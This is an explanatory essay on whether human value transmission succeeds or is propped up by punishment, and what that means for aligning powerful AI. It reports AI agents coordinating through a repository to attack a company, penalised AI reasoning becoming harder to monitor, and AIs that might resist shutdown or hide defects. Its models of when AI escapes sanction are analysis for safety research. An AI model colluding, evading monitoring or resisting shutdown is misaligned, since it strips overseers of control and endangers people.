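# Social enforcement and imperfect value transmission: whether human moral upbringing succeeds or is only backed up by punishment

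## The argument that enforcement makes up for imperfect moral upbringing

Value transmission is the process by which a learner comes to hold values that other people try to instil. The learner is usually a child, taught by parents, relatives, schools and other children. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face a similar task, which researchers call alignment. It means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. People have far more experience giving values to children than to any other intelligent being, so those who disagree about how hard alignment will be often argue about child-rearing.

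Much of that argument depends on what people learn from their upbringing. Most adults rarely steal, perhaps because they have internalised a norm against it, or perhaps because they have learned that thieves get caught. An internalised norm is a rule that a person follows for its own sake, even when nobody would catch them breaking it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed this puzzle with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. They published the conversation as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In Alexander's telling, parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". He said that a few people, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught, but most others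 acquire at least some real aversion to theft, which later grows into a sense of ethics. Alexander asked whether an engineer could get the same result by copying the brain's size and structure into an AI and giving it a child's experience. Yudkowsky thought not, at least with anything like current methods.

The question came up again in the comments on AI researcher Quintin Pope's essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a point-by-point rebuttal of a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Alex Turner, who had worked with Pope on a theory of how values form, objected that Yudkowsky's published arguments gave little support to so strong a claim. One commenter answered that people refrain from stealing mostly because society enforces the rule. Another observed that children do not always learn "don't steal", and that much of human culture exists to stop or punish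 those who learned something else. This commenter thought that law and order copes tolerably well with such people and would also cope with AIs of ordinary human strength, but expected trouble with stronger ones.

### The optimistic case from child-rearing

Nobody has a precise method for raising a good person. Parents contradict one another, punish some lapses and miss others, and cannot see what the child is thinking. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, wrote in a comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* that if a child enjoys defiant thoughts, the enjoyment may reward those thoughts hundreds or thousands of times a day, while a parent can withhold dessert only now and then. Yet billions of children raised this way have become adults with roughly decent values. If complicated values could be taught only by specifying them exactly, most upbringings should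 fail. They do not seem to, so perhaps such values are fairly easy to instil.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a case of this kind in a column for psychologists, *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*. She argues that humans have always had an alignment problem, because they have always had to produce autonomous, intelligent beings who share their values and can also revise or reject them. Caregivers manage this by handing on the goals of earlier generations and giving children a protected place to try out new ones. Gopnik adds that the resulting values have largely served the whole human community, "at least, so far".

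Gopnik also separates care from the social contract, in which people cooperate because each gives something up to get something back. A father looking after a helpless infant has extended his own interests to include the child's, rather than striking a bargain. If upbringing regularly produced motives like that toward people in general, they would behave well even if no one could retaliate. But Gopnik's evidence that caregivers succeed is that communities have done well, and communities also have police and gossip, which could help explain that success.

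Pope is similarly optimistic, based on a comparison of how brains and AI systems learn. The genome sets up the learning process, much as training code does for an AI, and the connections between neurons store what is learned, like the numerical weights in an artificial network. The genome influences values, for instance through the circuits that make some experiences rewarding, but in Pope's view a person learns most values and moral attitudes during life. Pope therefore considers human childhood a better guide to AI training than evolution, which adjusts the genome and passes on almost nothing an individual has learned. When asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) why anyone should study how people form their desires, Pope also gave a more practical reason, which is that researchers who want to align AI with human values should know how those values arise and how they might change.

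Pope objects to the "security mindset" that Yudkowsky recommends, the habit of assuming that an intelligent opponent will find every flaw. He imagines a parenting manual written with this mindset that promises provably correct children, and thinks its absurdity is evidence against the approach. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training process has no such opponent inside it, so Pope considers an alignment technique that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

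### The objection that an AI lacks a child's inborn equipment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the comparison with children. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that upbringing works because human infants are born with a large and intricate set of drives. Some children learn kindness and others cruelty, but the human brain comes prepared for both. An AI has a different origin and architecture, so kindergarten would affect it differently. They say training on human writing does not remove these differences, because an AI can imitate a drunk person without becoming drunk.

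Yudkowsky had given Alexander a more mechanical version. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, and he guessed that only about 7.5 megabytes describe how to wire a brain. Any inborn social faculty therefore has to be simple and reuse existing parts. His example is empathy. A brain can predict other people by using its own machinery to pretend to be them, and a small addition to that machinery makes a person feel some of what the other person feels, so an onlooker winces when someone drops a rock on their foot. Evolution kept this because it was useful to creatures who lived by trading favours. Training an AI would not necessarily produce the same arrangement.

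A commenter on Pope's essay compared dogs with cats. In the commenter's account, a scolded dog seems to conclude that the act was bad and is miserable doing it again even when its owner is in another country, while a scolded cat learns to check where its owner is looking before it approaches the kitchen counter. These are anecdotes, and the animals' motives are guesswork, but they illustrate how the same teaching method could produce "don't steal" in one kind of learner and "don't get caught" in another.

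Yudkowsky and Soares base the objection largely on the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which they say failed because human psychology is less malleable than the planners believed. One reader of the Alexander dialogue suspected that few serious attempts of this kind ever took place, and that better-run ones might have got further. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work critics say will destroy the world, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This criticism fairly describes the Soviet example, but the conclusion may still be true.

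The enforcement argument does not depend on any of this. If an AI had every inborn faculty of a human child and learned from its teachers exactly as well as a child does, Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would no longer apply, but the worry about enforcement would remain, because it concerns how well children learn in the first place. The enforcement objection could also fail while theirs held, since upbringing might work very well on humans without help from the police and still do nothing for an AI.

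### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the enforcement argument runs as follows.

1. Value transmission is approximate, and in some people it fails.
2. Societies stay livable because other people catch these failures and contain them.
3. Human success therefore shows failure tolerance, which is a society's ability to stay livable although transmission fails in some of its members. It does not show high transmission fidelity, which is how closely the values a learner ends up acting on match the values that were taught.
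4. Catching and containing failures requires a learner weak enough for others to sanction, that is, to make pay a cost for breaking a rule.
5. A superhuman AI may not be weak enough.
6. So the human record does not reassure us about such an AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that moral upbringing is imperfect. Alexander's example of sociopaths is enough to establish it, and Pope himself holds that any human, however moral, would act badly under extreme enough pain, starvation or exhaustion. He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because decent people avoid situations that would push them to it.

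Social enforcement here means everything others do to punish or prevent rule-breaking, from gossip and ostracism to law and force. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which people assert in a mild or a strong version. In the mild version, upbringing works for nearly everyone and enforcement deals with the few exceptions. In the strong version, which the commenter who wrote "mostly" seems to hold, enforcement keeps the typical person honest. If the mild version is true, moral teaching has still succeeded in a great many cases, and an AI developer could hope to copy it. There is much less to copy if the strong version is true.

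Self-interest, as well as punishment, may support good conduct. The forum writer Noosphere89 points out that modern capitalism works without people being aligned to one another because it can rely on selfishness. A baker has reason to treat customers well as long as they have money and the baker wants it. Noosphere89 worries that human labour, and even human existence, could lose its economic value once AI does the work, and that selfishness would then no longer protect anyone. A learner can thus escape the ordinary pressures on conduct by no longer needing other people, as well as by becoming too strong for them to punish.

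The step to premise 3 is weaker than it looks. A country can have both judges and well-raised citizens, so the existence of judges does not prove that upbringing is poor. With courts in place, an observer would expect a livable society whether upbringing is good or poor, so livability cannot show how faithfully values are transmitted. Anyone who cites it as proof that values are easy to instil is crediting parents with the work of the courts. The argument removes a reason for optimism, but it gives no reason to think that a given AI will turn out badly.

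Premise 4 relies on people being similar in power. Even the strongest and cleverest individuals sleep, need allies and can be overpowered by a few dozen determined neighbours. One commenter under Pope's essay argued that if ability roughly follows a bell curve, a society can limit the damage that any badly raised person or small group will do, even with rough methods of control. No such limit holds if a few agents are vastly more capable than everyone else. Another commenter thought that no single human, however intelligent, could threaten the species, but that one AI, or a team of AIs with shared aims, could act on the scale of an institution. An agent is beyond sanction when others cannot identify it as the culprit, cannot stop it, or cannot impose a penalty that outweighs what it gained from the crime.

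Pope's figure of 99% seems less reassuring when applied to AI systems that are beyond sanction. Among a thousand neighbours, 99% reliability leaves ten people, whom the other 990 can deal with. If a hundred AI systems are each beyond sanction and each have an independent 99% chance of having good values, the chance that all hundred turn out well is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If they are all copies of one model, the chance is 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases they all fail together. Pope proposes raising the 99% by training several versions and having them cross-check one another. That may well help, but it also brings back a form of enforcement, this time by other AI systems.

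The commenter who credited enforcement for human honesty drew a harsher conclusion, which doesn't depend on values being transmitted imperfectly. The commenter argued that people treat members of their own society well because society enforces it, but often treat farmed animals and weaker countries badly where nobody enforces good treatment. An AI that learned human morality perfectly might also learn to treat weaker outsiders badly, and humans would be the weaker outsiders. This conclusion goes further than the six premises and assumes that people's conduct toward outsiders reveals their real values, which is disputed.

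### A shop where nobody steals

Suppose a village shop goes a year without a theft. The customers may be honest, or they may be deterred by the camera over the door, knowing that the owner would recognise them and tell their families. Or the village's two habitual thieves may be in prison. The till and the stock would look the same in all three cases, so the absence of theft doesn't show which explanation is right.

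A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let $p$ be the share of customers who have internalised the norm against stealing, and let $d$ be the share of the other customers whom enforcement fails to hold back. The share who steal is then

$$T = (1 - p)\,d.$$

With perfect enforcement, $d$ is zero, so $T$ is zero whether 99% of the customers are honest at heart or none are. The owner can learn $p$ only by changing $d$. If he takes down the camera, leaves the shop unattended with an open cash box, and makes sure everyone knows that no one will ever check, $d$ rises toward one and the share who steal approaches $1 - p$. Few thefts would suggest that upbringing, rather than the camera, had kept most customers from stealing. The test would also have to include the two men in prison, because otherwise it would leave out the people whom enforcement had already removed.

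Real tests of this kind are messier. Customers may not believe that the owner has stopped checking. Some honest people stay honest only while others do, so a few early thefts could lead them to steal too, which would lower $p$.

Alexander's story implies that a childhood lesson sticks, but Byrnes thinks this is the exception, like a childhood phobia that lasts into adulthood. In his account, people keep adjusting to whatever feels rewarding in their present company, which is why adults slip back into old family roles at the holidays. He doesn't attribute good conduct to fear alone, because he thinks people also have an inborn drive to take pride in following norms. But if he is right that people keep adjusting, the shop could pass its first unguarded week and still fail by the end of the year.

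The size of the temptation also matters. A customer who doesn't steal an unguarded chocolate bar gives up very little. An agent that no one can punish might be able to take a country's wealth, and the customer's restraint is weak evidence that such an agent would hold back.

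## In theory: how punishment contains failures and when it stops working

### Four effects of punishment

When a court sends a thief to prison, the sentence can reduce theft in four ways. Other people may decide not to steal because the expected penalty outweighs the gain, which is called deterrence. The thief cannot rob shops while in prison. Prison may also make the thief less willing to steal after release. And people who hear about the case, including children, learn how seriously their society takes theft.

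Deterrence and removal leave a person's values as they were. A deterred thief still wants the money and would take it if the risk fell. Correction and teaching change what people value, so they are part of value transmission as much as enforcement. A boy whose parents send him to his room for hitting his sister may, at forty, still refuse to hit anyone, even when nobody is watching.

This overlap matters because the enforcement argument treats punishment as a backup for when upbringing fails. If punishment works mainly by teaching, it has to work only while the learner is weak, as every child is. A developer could likewise penalise an AI system during training, long before it became dangerous. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which adapts human methods against collusion to AI agents, lists such penalties alongside restrictions on an agent's tools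 and exclusion from the network where agents interact. A penalty in training changes the system, so it is closer to correction than to deterrence. Restriction and exclusion are forms of removal, and someone must be able to impose them for as long as the agent runs.

Punishment can also teach the wrong lesson. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that parents and tutors tell children to be just for the sake of their reputation, so a clever child concludes that seeming just is enough. If parents had praised justice for itself from the start, he says, everyone "would have been his own watchman". *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an article that applies criminology to recent AI incidents, describes a modern parallel in experiments where penalising AI systems for their visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor.

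### When a penalty is large enough

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that agreements "without the sword, are but words". He argued that people keep their agreements only if they fear a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them.

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned this idea into a formula. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let $g$ be the gain from the offence, $p$ the chance that the offender is caught and convicted, and $s$ the sanction, measured in the same units as the gain. For someone indifferent to risk, with nothing better to do, punishment deters the offence when

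$$p\,s > g.$$

Suppose a theft brings 100 and the sanction is 1,000. The chance of being caught must then exceed 10% to make theft unprofitable. If the police catch one thief in twenty, the expected penalty is 50 and theft is still profitable, but catching one in five raises the expected penalty to 200, which is more than the theft brings.

The threshold is lower if a convicted thief loses the loot. The thief above keeps it, but in a variant from an article on the legal site FindLaw, the convicted offender loses it, and the chance of detection needs to exceed only 100/1,100, or about 9%. The threshold is also lower for people with better honest prospects. A thief who could earn 30 from honest work in the same time gives up that 30 by stealing, so a 7% chance of conviction is enough to deter him.

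A severe penalty can make up for poor detection. If the police catch only 1% of thieves, a sanction above 10,000 still deters a theft of 100. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously, because policing costs money. But there is a limit, $S$, to what others can take from an offender. If the probability of conviction is $p$, punishment cannot deter a gain larger than $pS$, and even certain conviction cannot deter a gain larger than $S$.

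Becker's offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. That sounds like the strong version of premise 2, in which enforcement keeps the typical person honest. His full equation leaves room for upbringing, however. It has a catch-all term that covers a person's willingness to break the law, and Becker allowed that education could make people more law-abiding. Writing $c$ for a person's own aversion to the act, the person refrains when

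$$p\,s + c > g.$$

A customer with an aversion worth 150 leaves the 100 alone even without police, while one with no aversion leaves it alone only when $ps$ exceeds 100. If nobody can detect or punish an agent, $ps$ is zero and the agent refrains only if $c$ exceeds $g$. An agent able to take a great deal therefore needs a strong aversion to taking even a little, unless its aversion grows with the size of the crime. People's aversion sometimes does grow this way, so an employee who takes pens home from the office may never consider emptying the safe.

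### How greater ability changes the terms

A more capable agent can hide better, has less to fear from a given penalty and can take more. These effects multiply. If the chance of conviction is 20%, the sanction is 1,000 and the gain is 100, the expected penalty is 200, twice the gain. Halving both the chance of conviction and the sanction while doubling the gain cuts the expected penalty to 50 and raises the gain to 200, so the expected penalty is now a quarter of the gain. Each change is modest, and halving the chance of conviction alone would only have made the expected penalty equal to the gain, leaving the agent indifferent.

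With AI, even identifying the offender may be hard. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, the law must be able to tell agents apart before it can hold any of them responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that such agents do not, by default, value money or freedom, so it is also unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that if an AI outside human control could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might have little effect on it.

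Some lawyers are more hopeful. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, argue that an AI can be deterred even if nobody could meaningfully blame it, because it treats sanctions as disadvantages, like the perfectly calculating person of economic theory. *How to Count AIs* addresses the objection that AI systems feel no fear or pain. It notes that agents have goals, in the sense that their behaviour tends to bring about particular outcomes, so a penalty that obstructs those outcomes could influence them.

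Becker's inequality does not depend on fear, and a calculating agent might respond to expected penalties more reliably than a drunk teenager would. But it would also break the rule whenever the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. Nerantzi and Sartor's argument therefore applies to an AI that others can still catch and penalise, but punishment offers little protection from one they cannot.

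Developers could try to raise $s$ by building an AI that cares about its own money or survival. *Governing AI Agents* warns that an agent with its own money would have conflicts of interest with the people it works for, and that an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly warns that an AI that wanted to keep operating might conceal its defects. A human burglar who dreads prison also has a reason to run from the police. Societies can live with that because the police usually outnumber the burglar, but the same motive is much more dangerous in an agent that no one can catch.

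Ability can also discourage crime, because a brilliant agent may have excellent honest opportunities to give up. This protection lasts only while the agent gains more from honest dealing than from taking. As Noosphere89 feared, it could disappear once the agent no longer needs anything that people produce.

### How much failure a society can absorb

Every society fails to deter some people, so to survive it must also contain them. Containment means stopping, removing or correcting people who failed to learn moral values, to limit the harm they do.

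In a hypothetical society of 1,000,000 people, each person produces 10 units a year, for a total of 10 million. Upbringing fails in 2% of them, and each of these 20,000 people destroys 10 units a year. The society loses 200,000 units, or 2% of its annual output. If enforcement prevents 90% of the damage, the loss falls to 0.2%.

If a single all-powerful agent is in charge instead, with a 2% chance of having bad values and destroying everything, the expected loss is again 2%. No one can reduce it by stopping the agent. To match the 0.2% expected loss of the society with enforcement, the agent's chance of failure must be 0.2%, a tenth of an ordinary person's.

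Two situations with the same expected loss can carry very different risks. If people fail independently of one another, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 140 and will nearly always fall between 19,500 and 20,500 a year. The society can plan for a loss of that size and repair it. With the all-powerful agent, there is a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 2% chance that nobody is left to repair the damage.

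| Arrangement | What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A million people, no enforcement | About 20,000 fail every year | 2% |
| A million people, enforcement stops nine tenths of the damage | About 20,000 fail, with a tenth of the damage | 0.2% |
| One all-powerful agent, 2% chance of failure | Usually nothing, otherwise total loss | 2% |
| One all-powerful agent, 0.2% chance of failure | Usually nothing, otherwise total loss | 0.2% |

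The factor of ten comes from the assumption that enforcement stops 90% of the damage. If enforcement stopped only half, the agent would need to be twice as reliable, and if it stopped 99%, a hundred times as reliable.

It also matters whether the agent faces the risk once or every year. If its values are fixed at the start, a single 0.2% risk of total loss is enough to match the contained society. If its values might drift, good initial values are far from enough, because a fresh 0.2% risk each year adds up to about an 18% chance of total loss within a century. Keeping the average loss over that century down to 0.2% of output would require a yearly risk of around 1 in 25,000, about 500 times lower than the original 2%.

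Some of the other assumptions make human society look better than it is. The example treats enforcement as free, but by Becker's figures, the United States spent about $6 billion on police, courts, prisons and private precautions in 1965, out of a total crime cost of $21 billion. The total was almost 4% of national income, so enforcement alone cost a little over 1%. Spending 1% of output on enforcement raises the contained society's loss from 0.2% to 1.2%. An all-powerful agent could then match that loss with a 1.2% chance of failure, which would make it less than twice as reliable as an ordinary person.

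The example also caps the damage at 10 units per failed person. One general who started a war and destroyed a million units would do five times the harm that all 20,000 ordinary offenders would do without police. A society can tolerate poor upbringing only while most people have little power to do harm. Better weapons reduce that tolerance, even if parents do as well as before.

The assumption that people fail independently is just as important. It does not hold for copies of one AI model, whose failures are correlated because they share the same flaws. If the million people were replaced with a million copies of a single model that has a 2% chance of bad values, the expected number of failures would still be 20,000, but the actual number would be either zero or a million. In the bad case, the AI police would have the same flaw as the AI burglars, so enforcement would stop nothing. The expected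 loss would return to 2%, even though no single copy is especially powerful.

Using a variety of models makes widespread failure much less likely. Suppose the million agents consist of 10,000 copies each of a hundred different models, and each model independently has a 2% chance of failing. The probability that more than ten models fail is below 1 in 100,000, so sound agents would almost always outnumber flawed ones by at least nine to one. But the failures may not be independent, because companies that train on much the same text by much the same methods could easily produce models with the same flaw.

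A recent incident falls between these extremes. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents from one internal OpenAI research model used a software repository as a message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No human directed the attack. Seven hundred is far more than expected if each agent had an independent 2% chance of going wrong. Yet many agents on the board apparently did not join in, so even copies of one model do not always behave alike. Human failures are also correlated, as in riots and civil wars, but people have different parents and histories, and whole populations rarely go wrong at once.

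### How much power a person can have before punishment fails

Philosophers discussed agents who could not be punished long before computers existed. In *The Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave identically if each had such a ring. The ring removes any chance of detection without changing anything else about its owner.

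Glaucon does not believe the view he is presenting and wants Socrates to refute it. His story is not evidence of what a just man would do, but it suggests a stricter test than an unattended shop. Glaucon would also take away the just man's good reputation, so that he suffers for his honesty, because otherwise he might be honest for the rewards. The story also shows how one kind of impunity can lead to another, since Gyges at first escapes punishment only by hiding, but no longer needs to hide once he is king.

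Hobbes thought that differences in natural strength mattered little, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. The comparison that matters is between one person's power and the combined power of everyone who might join against them. Hobbes thought the number of allies people need to be safe depends on how strong the enemy is, since a few extra fighters can decide a conflict between small groups. Enough people can usually be found against a human enemy, but Hobbes's argument does not guarantee that enough exist for every possible enemy.

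Hobbes also considered an objector he called the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a promise if breaking it would bring enough power to ignore everyone else. Hobbes replied that no one can count on such a scheme succeeding. A known promise-breaker also loses the allies without whom nobody survives, and someone who wins a throne by rebellion teaches others to rebel in the same way. These are good reasons for a human being to keep promises, but they would not apply to an agent that could predict the outcome, needed no allies and left no rival strong enough to follow its example.

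The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak ever to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought compassion would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would not apply, and the creatures could own nothing except by permission. Kindness would be the only check on their masters. *Hume on Resentment* explains that these creatures can obey and resent their position, but they are not parties to the conventions that create rights and do not benefit from them.

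Hume's examples suggest that kindness is unreliable. He wrote that Europeans imagined they had this kind of power over the native peoples of America and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. He thought women had often fared better. Men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but women could commonly win over individual men and so break up the alliance. If he was right, a weaker group has some protection as long as the stronger group does not act together.

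In *Laws and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treats rough equality as one of the basic facts on which law rests. No individual is strong enough to dominate others for long without help. If some people were vastly stronger, wrongdoers might overpower the supporters of law and order, and attempts to punish them could be as dangerous as the crimes. The weak would then have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get.

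Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who drew their food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would have little point among them, because nobody could be hurt or starved. But if only a few people had shells, the others would still need the rules and could not enforce them against those few.

Hart's account also complicates the choice between the mild and strong versions of premise 2. In his view, fear of punishment is not the normal reason for obeying. Many people would cooperate willingly, but only a fool would keep the rules while others exploited them, so sanctions reassure the willing that they will not be victims. The state in turn needs these willing people to coerce the rest. On this view, a crime wave after the police disappeared would not prove that fear had held most people back,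 because some would have stopped cooperating when they no longer trusted their neighbours. Hart's willing citizens are not necessarily virtuous, though, since he includes those who obey because it serves their long-term interests.

### Law as a coalition against whoever dominates

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2010 that even if law requires rough equality, humans would not necessarily lose its protection once machines become much stronger than they are. She was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested relying on law for protection from superintelligent machines.

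A single powerful AI might well take a single person's property if it could put the property to better use and theft had little downside. Grace thought it was a mistake to generalise from this case to a world with many AIs and many people. Without law, the strongest coalition in any group takes what it likes. Law works because a very large group commits in advance to defending whoever is being dominated, so anyone who attacks a weaker party faces opponents who are stronger still. In this model, individual strength matters less than whether most of the total power remains committed to the law.

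Overturning such a system takes a conspiracy of the powerful, which is hard to organise because the plotters have to win over a majority, weighted by power, before anyone alerts the rest. Each person they approach risks punishment merely for keeping quiet. Suppose everyone approached has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs two recruits stays secret 90% of the time, compared with 8% for one that needs fifty.

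These numbers support Grace's claim that many strong agents are safer than a few, and that one is the worst case. An agent more powerful than everyone else combined already has a majority. An agent with 45% of all power can also cause trouble, because it needs allies with only a little over 5% and may be able to bribe or frighten them. Three agents that together hold a majority need to agree only among themselves. Grace argued that if thousands of agents share the power, the situation is much like human society today, and humans could be safe even though they are individually helpless.

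Correlated failure weakens this part of the argument. If the thousands are copies of one model, a plotter may need to persuade only one, because whatever persuades it will probably persuade the rest. In the example, the chance of secrecy would be 95% however many copies there were. Having many agents therefore protects against a plot only if they decide differently from one another.

Grace thought that even if the powerful could coordinate, many would still hesitate, because a majority that robs one minority makes it easier to rob another, and those who joined the first robbery might be victims of a later one. Becker's condition applies here too, with the risk of becoming a victim replacing the risk of conviction. If an agent would gain 10 by joining the theft and lose 100 as a later victim, it should refuse when joining raises its chance of becoming a victim by more than 10 percentage points,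 but the increase may not be that large.

A clear line between a strong group and a weak one makes it easier for the strong to attack the weak. Grace described such a line as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone on the strong side expects the others to turn on the weak, they can all do so without plotting, so there is no plot for anyone to report. If no other division is as obvious, the attack also looks like a special case and sets less of a precedent. Grace therefore favoured a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, connected to people by trade and friendship, and warned against giving humans and machines separate laws.

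History suggests this danger is serious. As Hart pointed out, a legal system can apply its rules impartially among its beneficiaries while leaving a vast slave population with no protection from violence or theft. Slave owners don't need to fear being enslaved next if everyone agrees on who can be a slave. Humans and AI systems differ in origin, body and needs, so the line between them may be at least as easy to see as those that human societies have used. In Grace's model, powerful agents could keep the peace among themselves but would have much less reason to include everyone else.

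Grace also acknowledged that compassion might provide some of the protection credited to law. Most people would probably refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they were sure of getting away with it, so the safety of left-handed people is little evidence of the legal coalition's strength. The behaviour of people without empathy does not settle the matter either, because they live among neighbours who mostly have it, under rules designed for such neighbours. They might behave very differently in a society made up entirely of people like themselves.

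## Surveys, twin studies and crime records: how well values pass on

The 2% failure rate for upbringing in the example of a million people was made up. To find real figures, psychologists ask parents and children about their values and compare the answers, and criminologists count the offences people commit. Everyone they study lives under ordinary enforcement, so neither method can show how people would behave without it. But the results do show how closely family members' values resemble one another, and how often moral teaching fails badly enough to leave a victim.

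### How closely children resemble their parents

In most studies, parents and children answer the same questionnaire, and researchers calculate the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 1 means the parent's score predicts the child's perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't predict it at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences among children that the parents' scores predict, so a correlation of .3 corresponds to 9%.

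One of the largest reviews, Degner and Dalege's *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (2013), combined 131 studies of prejudice and other attitudes to social groups, covering more than 45,000 parent–child pairs. It found a medium-sized average correlation, which by the usual convention means about .3. At that strength, a parent who is more prejudiced than most parents has roughly a 60% chance of having a child who is more prejudiced than most children, compared with 50% if parents' and children's attitudes were unrelated. Parents and children also have moderately similar attitudes to work, across 30 studies of 19,987 people in 11 countries, although the resemblance to fathers weakens as children grow up.

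*How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an early survey of undergraduates, their parents and their friends, in which religion and party politics passed from parent to child more strongly than reading horoscopes or preferring tea to coffee. Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen (2025), in *Socialisation and ethnic majorities’ attitudes towards ethnic minorities*, combined 75 studies and found that people's attitudes to minorities matched the norms of their peers more closely than those of their parents. But some of the match with peers may come from people choosing friends who already agree with them.

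Resemblance between generations is weakest in parenting itself. Kerr and Branje (2025), in *Intergenerational stability in parenting across two generations*, reviewed studies that followed families over three generations and found an average correlation of only .12 between how people's parents raised them and how they raised their own children. If each generation learned parenting only from the one before, the correlation would fall to about .014 after two generations. Communities stay livable for much longer than that, so families handing down a method of upbringing cannot be the main reason. The remaining possible explanations are norms shared by a whole community, inborn dispositions and enforcement.

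Children's moral judgments begin to resemble their mothers' at an early age. For *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* (2019), Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues told 56 German children aged three to six a series of stories in which a ball rolls towards five children. In one story, someone can divert the ball so that it hurts a single child instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a child with a big backpack off a bridge into its path. The mothers answered the same questions on paper a few months later.

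Mother and child agreed 71.1% of the time. When the researchers matched children with mothers at random, repeating this 1,000 times, average agreement fell to 57.5%. Random answers would agree half the time, so about 8 percentage points of the agreement came from opinions common to the whole group, and about 14 points were specific to the family. The family's part looks large partly because philosophers designed these dilemmas to divide people. Strangers would presumably agree far more often about whether it is all right to steal a friend's toy.

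### Genes and the shared home

Children can share their parents' values without having been taught them. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020), a handbook chapter, describes four possible causes of the similarity: parents influence children, children influence parents, the two share genes, and the same surroundings shape them both.

Twins help separate these causes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are probably the reason. Suppose identical twins correlate at .50 on some value and fraternal twins at .30. In the simplest model, genes account for twice the gap, or 40% of the differences between people. The shared home accounts for another 10%, the rest of the identical twins' resemblance. The remaining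 50% comes from experiences the twins don't share, such as different friends, and from measurement error.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, added parents to this design. They asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and the twins' parents, how much they resembled imaginary people, such as someone who wants to help others or someone who likes to be in charge. Most parent–child correlations were between .05 and .23. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and the environment that parents provided accounted for 1%. Other parts of the twins' shared environment accounted for 7%, and unshared experiences and measurement error for 65%. Correcting for measurement error raised the genetic share to 37% but left the parental share at 1%.

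Most other studies of values find that the shared home matters less than genes, but they differ on how much genes matter. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant genetic shares ranging from 24.5% to 85.7%. Moral judgments may be different. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* reports that the only earlier direct test found little genetic influence on them.

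Social dominance orientation, a preference for ranking some groups above others, is especially relevant to the worry that a powerful AI might learn to treat weaker outsiders as people often do. Guidetti, Carraro and Castelli (2021), in *Children's inequality aversion in intergroup contexts*, told 154 White children in northern Italy about two White children handing out sweets. One gave five each to a White child and a Black child, and the other gave the White child eight and the Black child two. On average, the children said they preferred the one who shared equally, but this preference was weaker in children whose mothers favoured social hierarchy more strongly.

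Twin research gives reason to doubt that parents teach this preference. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German twin families and found hardly any non-genetic transmission of it from parents, though they found some for authoritarianism, a preference for established conventions and collective security. But the twins were between 14 and 29, so parents could still influence younger children in ways that later fade.

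The shared home seems to matter more for bad behaviour than for stated values. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors*, an adoption study from 2024, cites earlier research that attributes about 50% of the differences in antisocial behaviour to genes and about 20% to the shared environment. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025) gives similar figures for conduct problems reported by parents, with the shared environment explaining 11% of the differences at age seven, 23% at nine and 18% at twelve. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of research on early conduct problems, reports that genes explain more of the differences in aggression than in rule-breaking.

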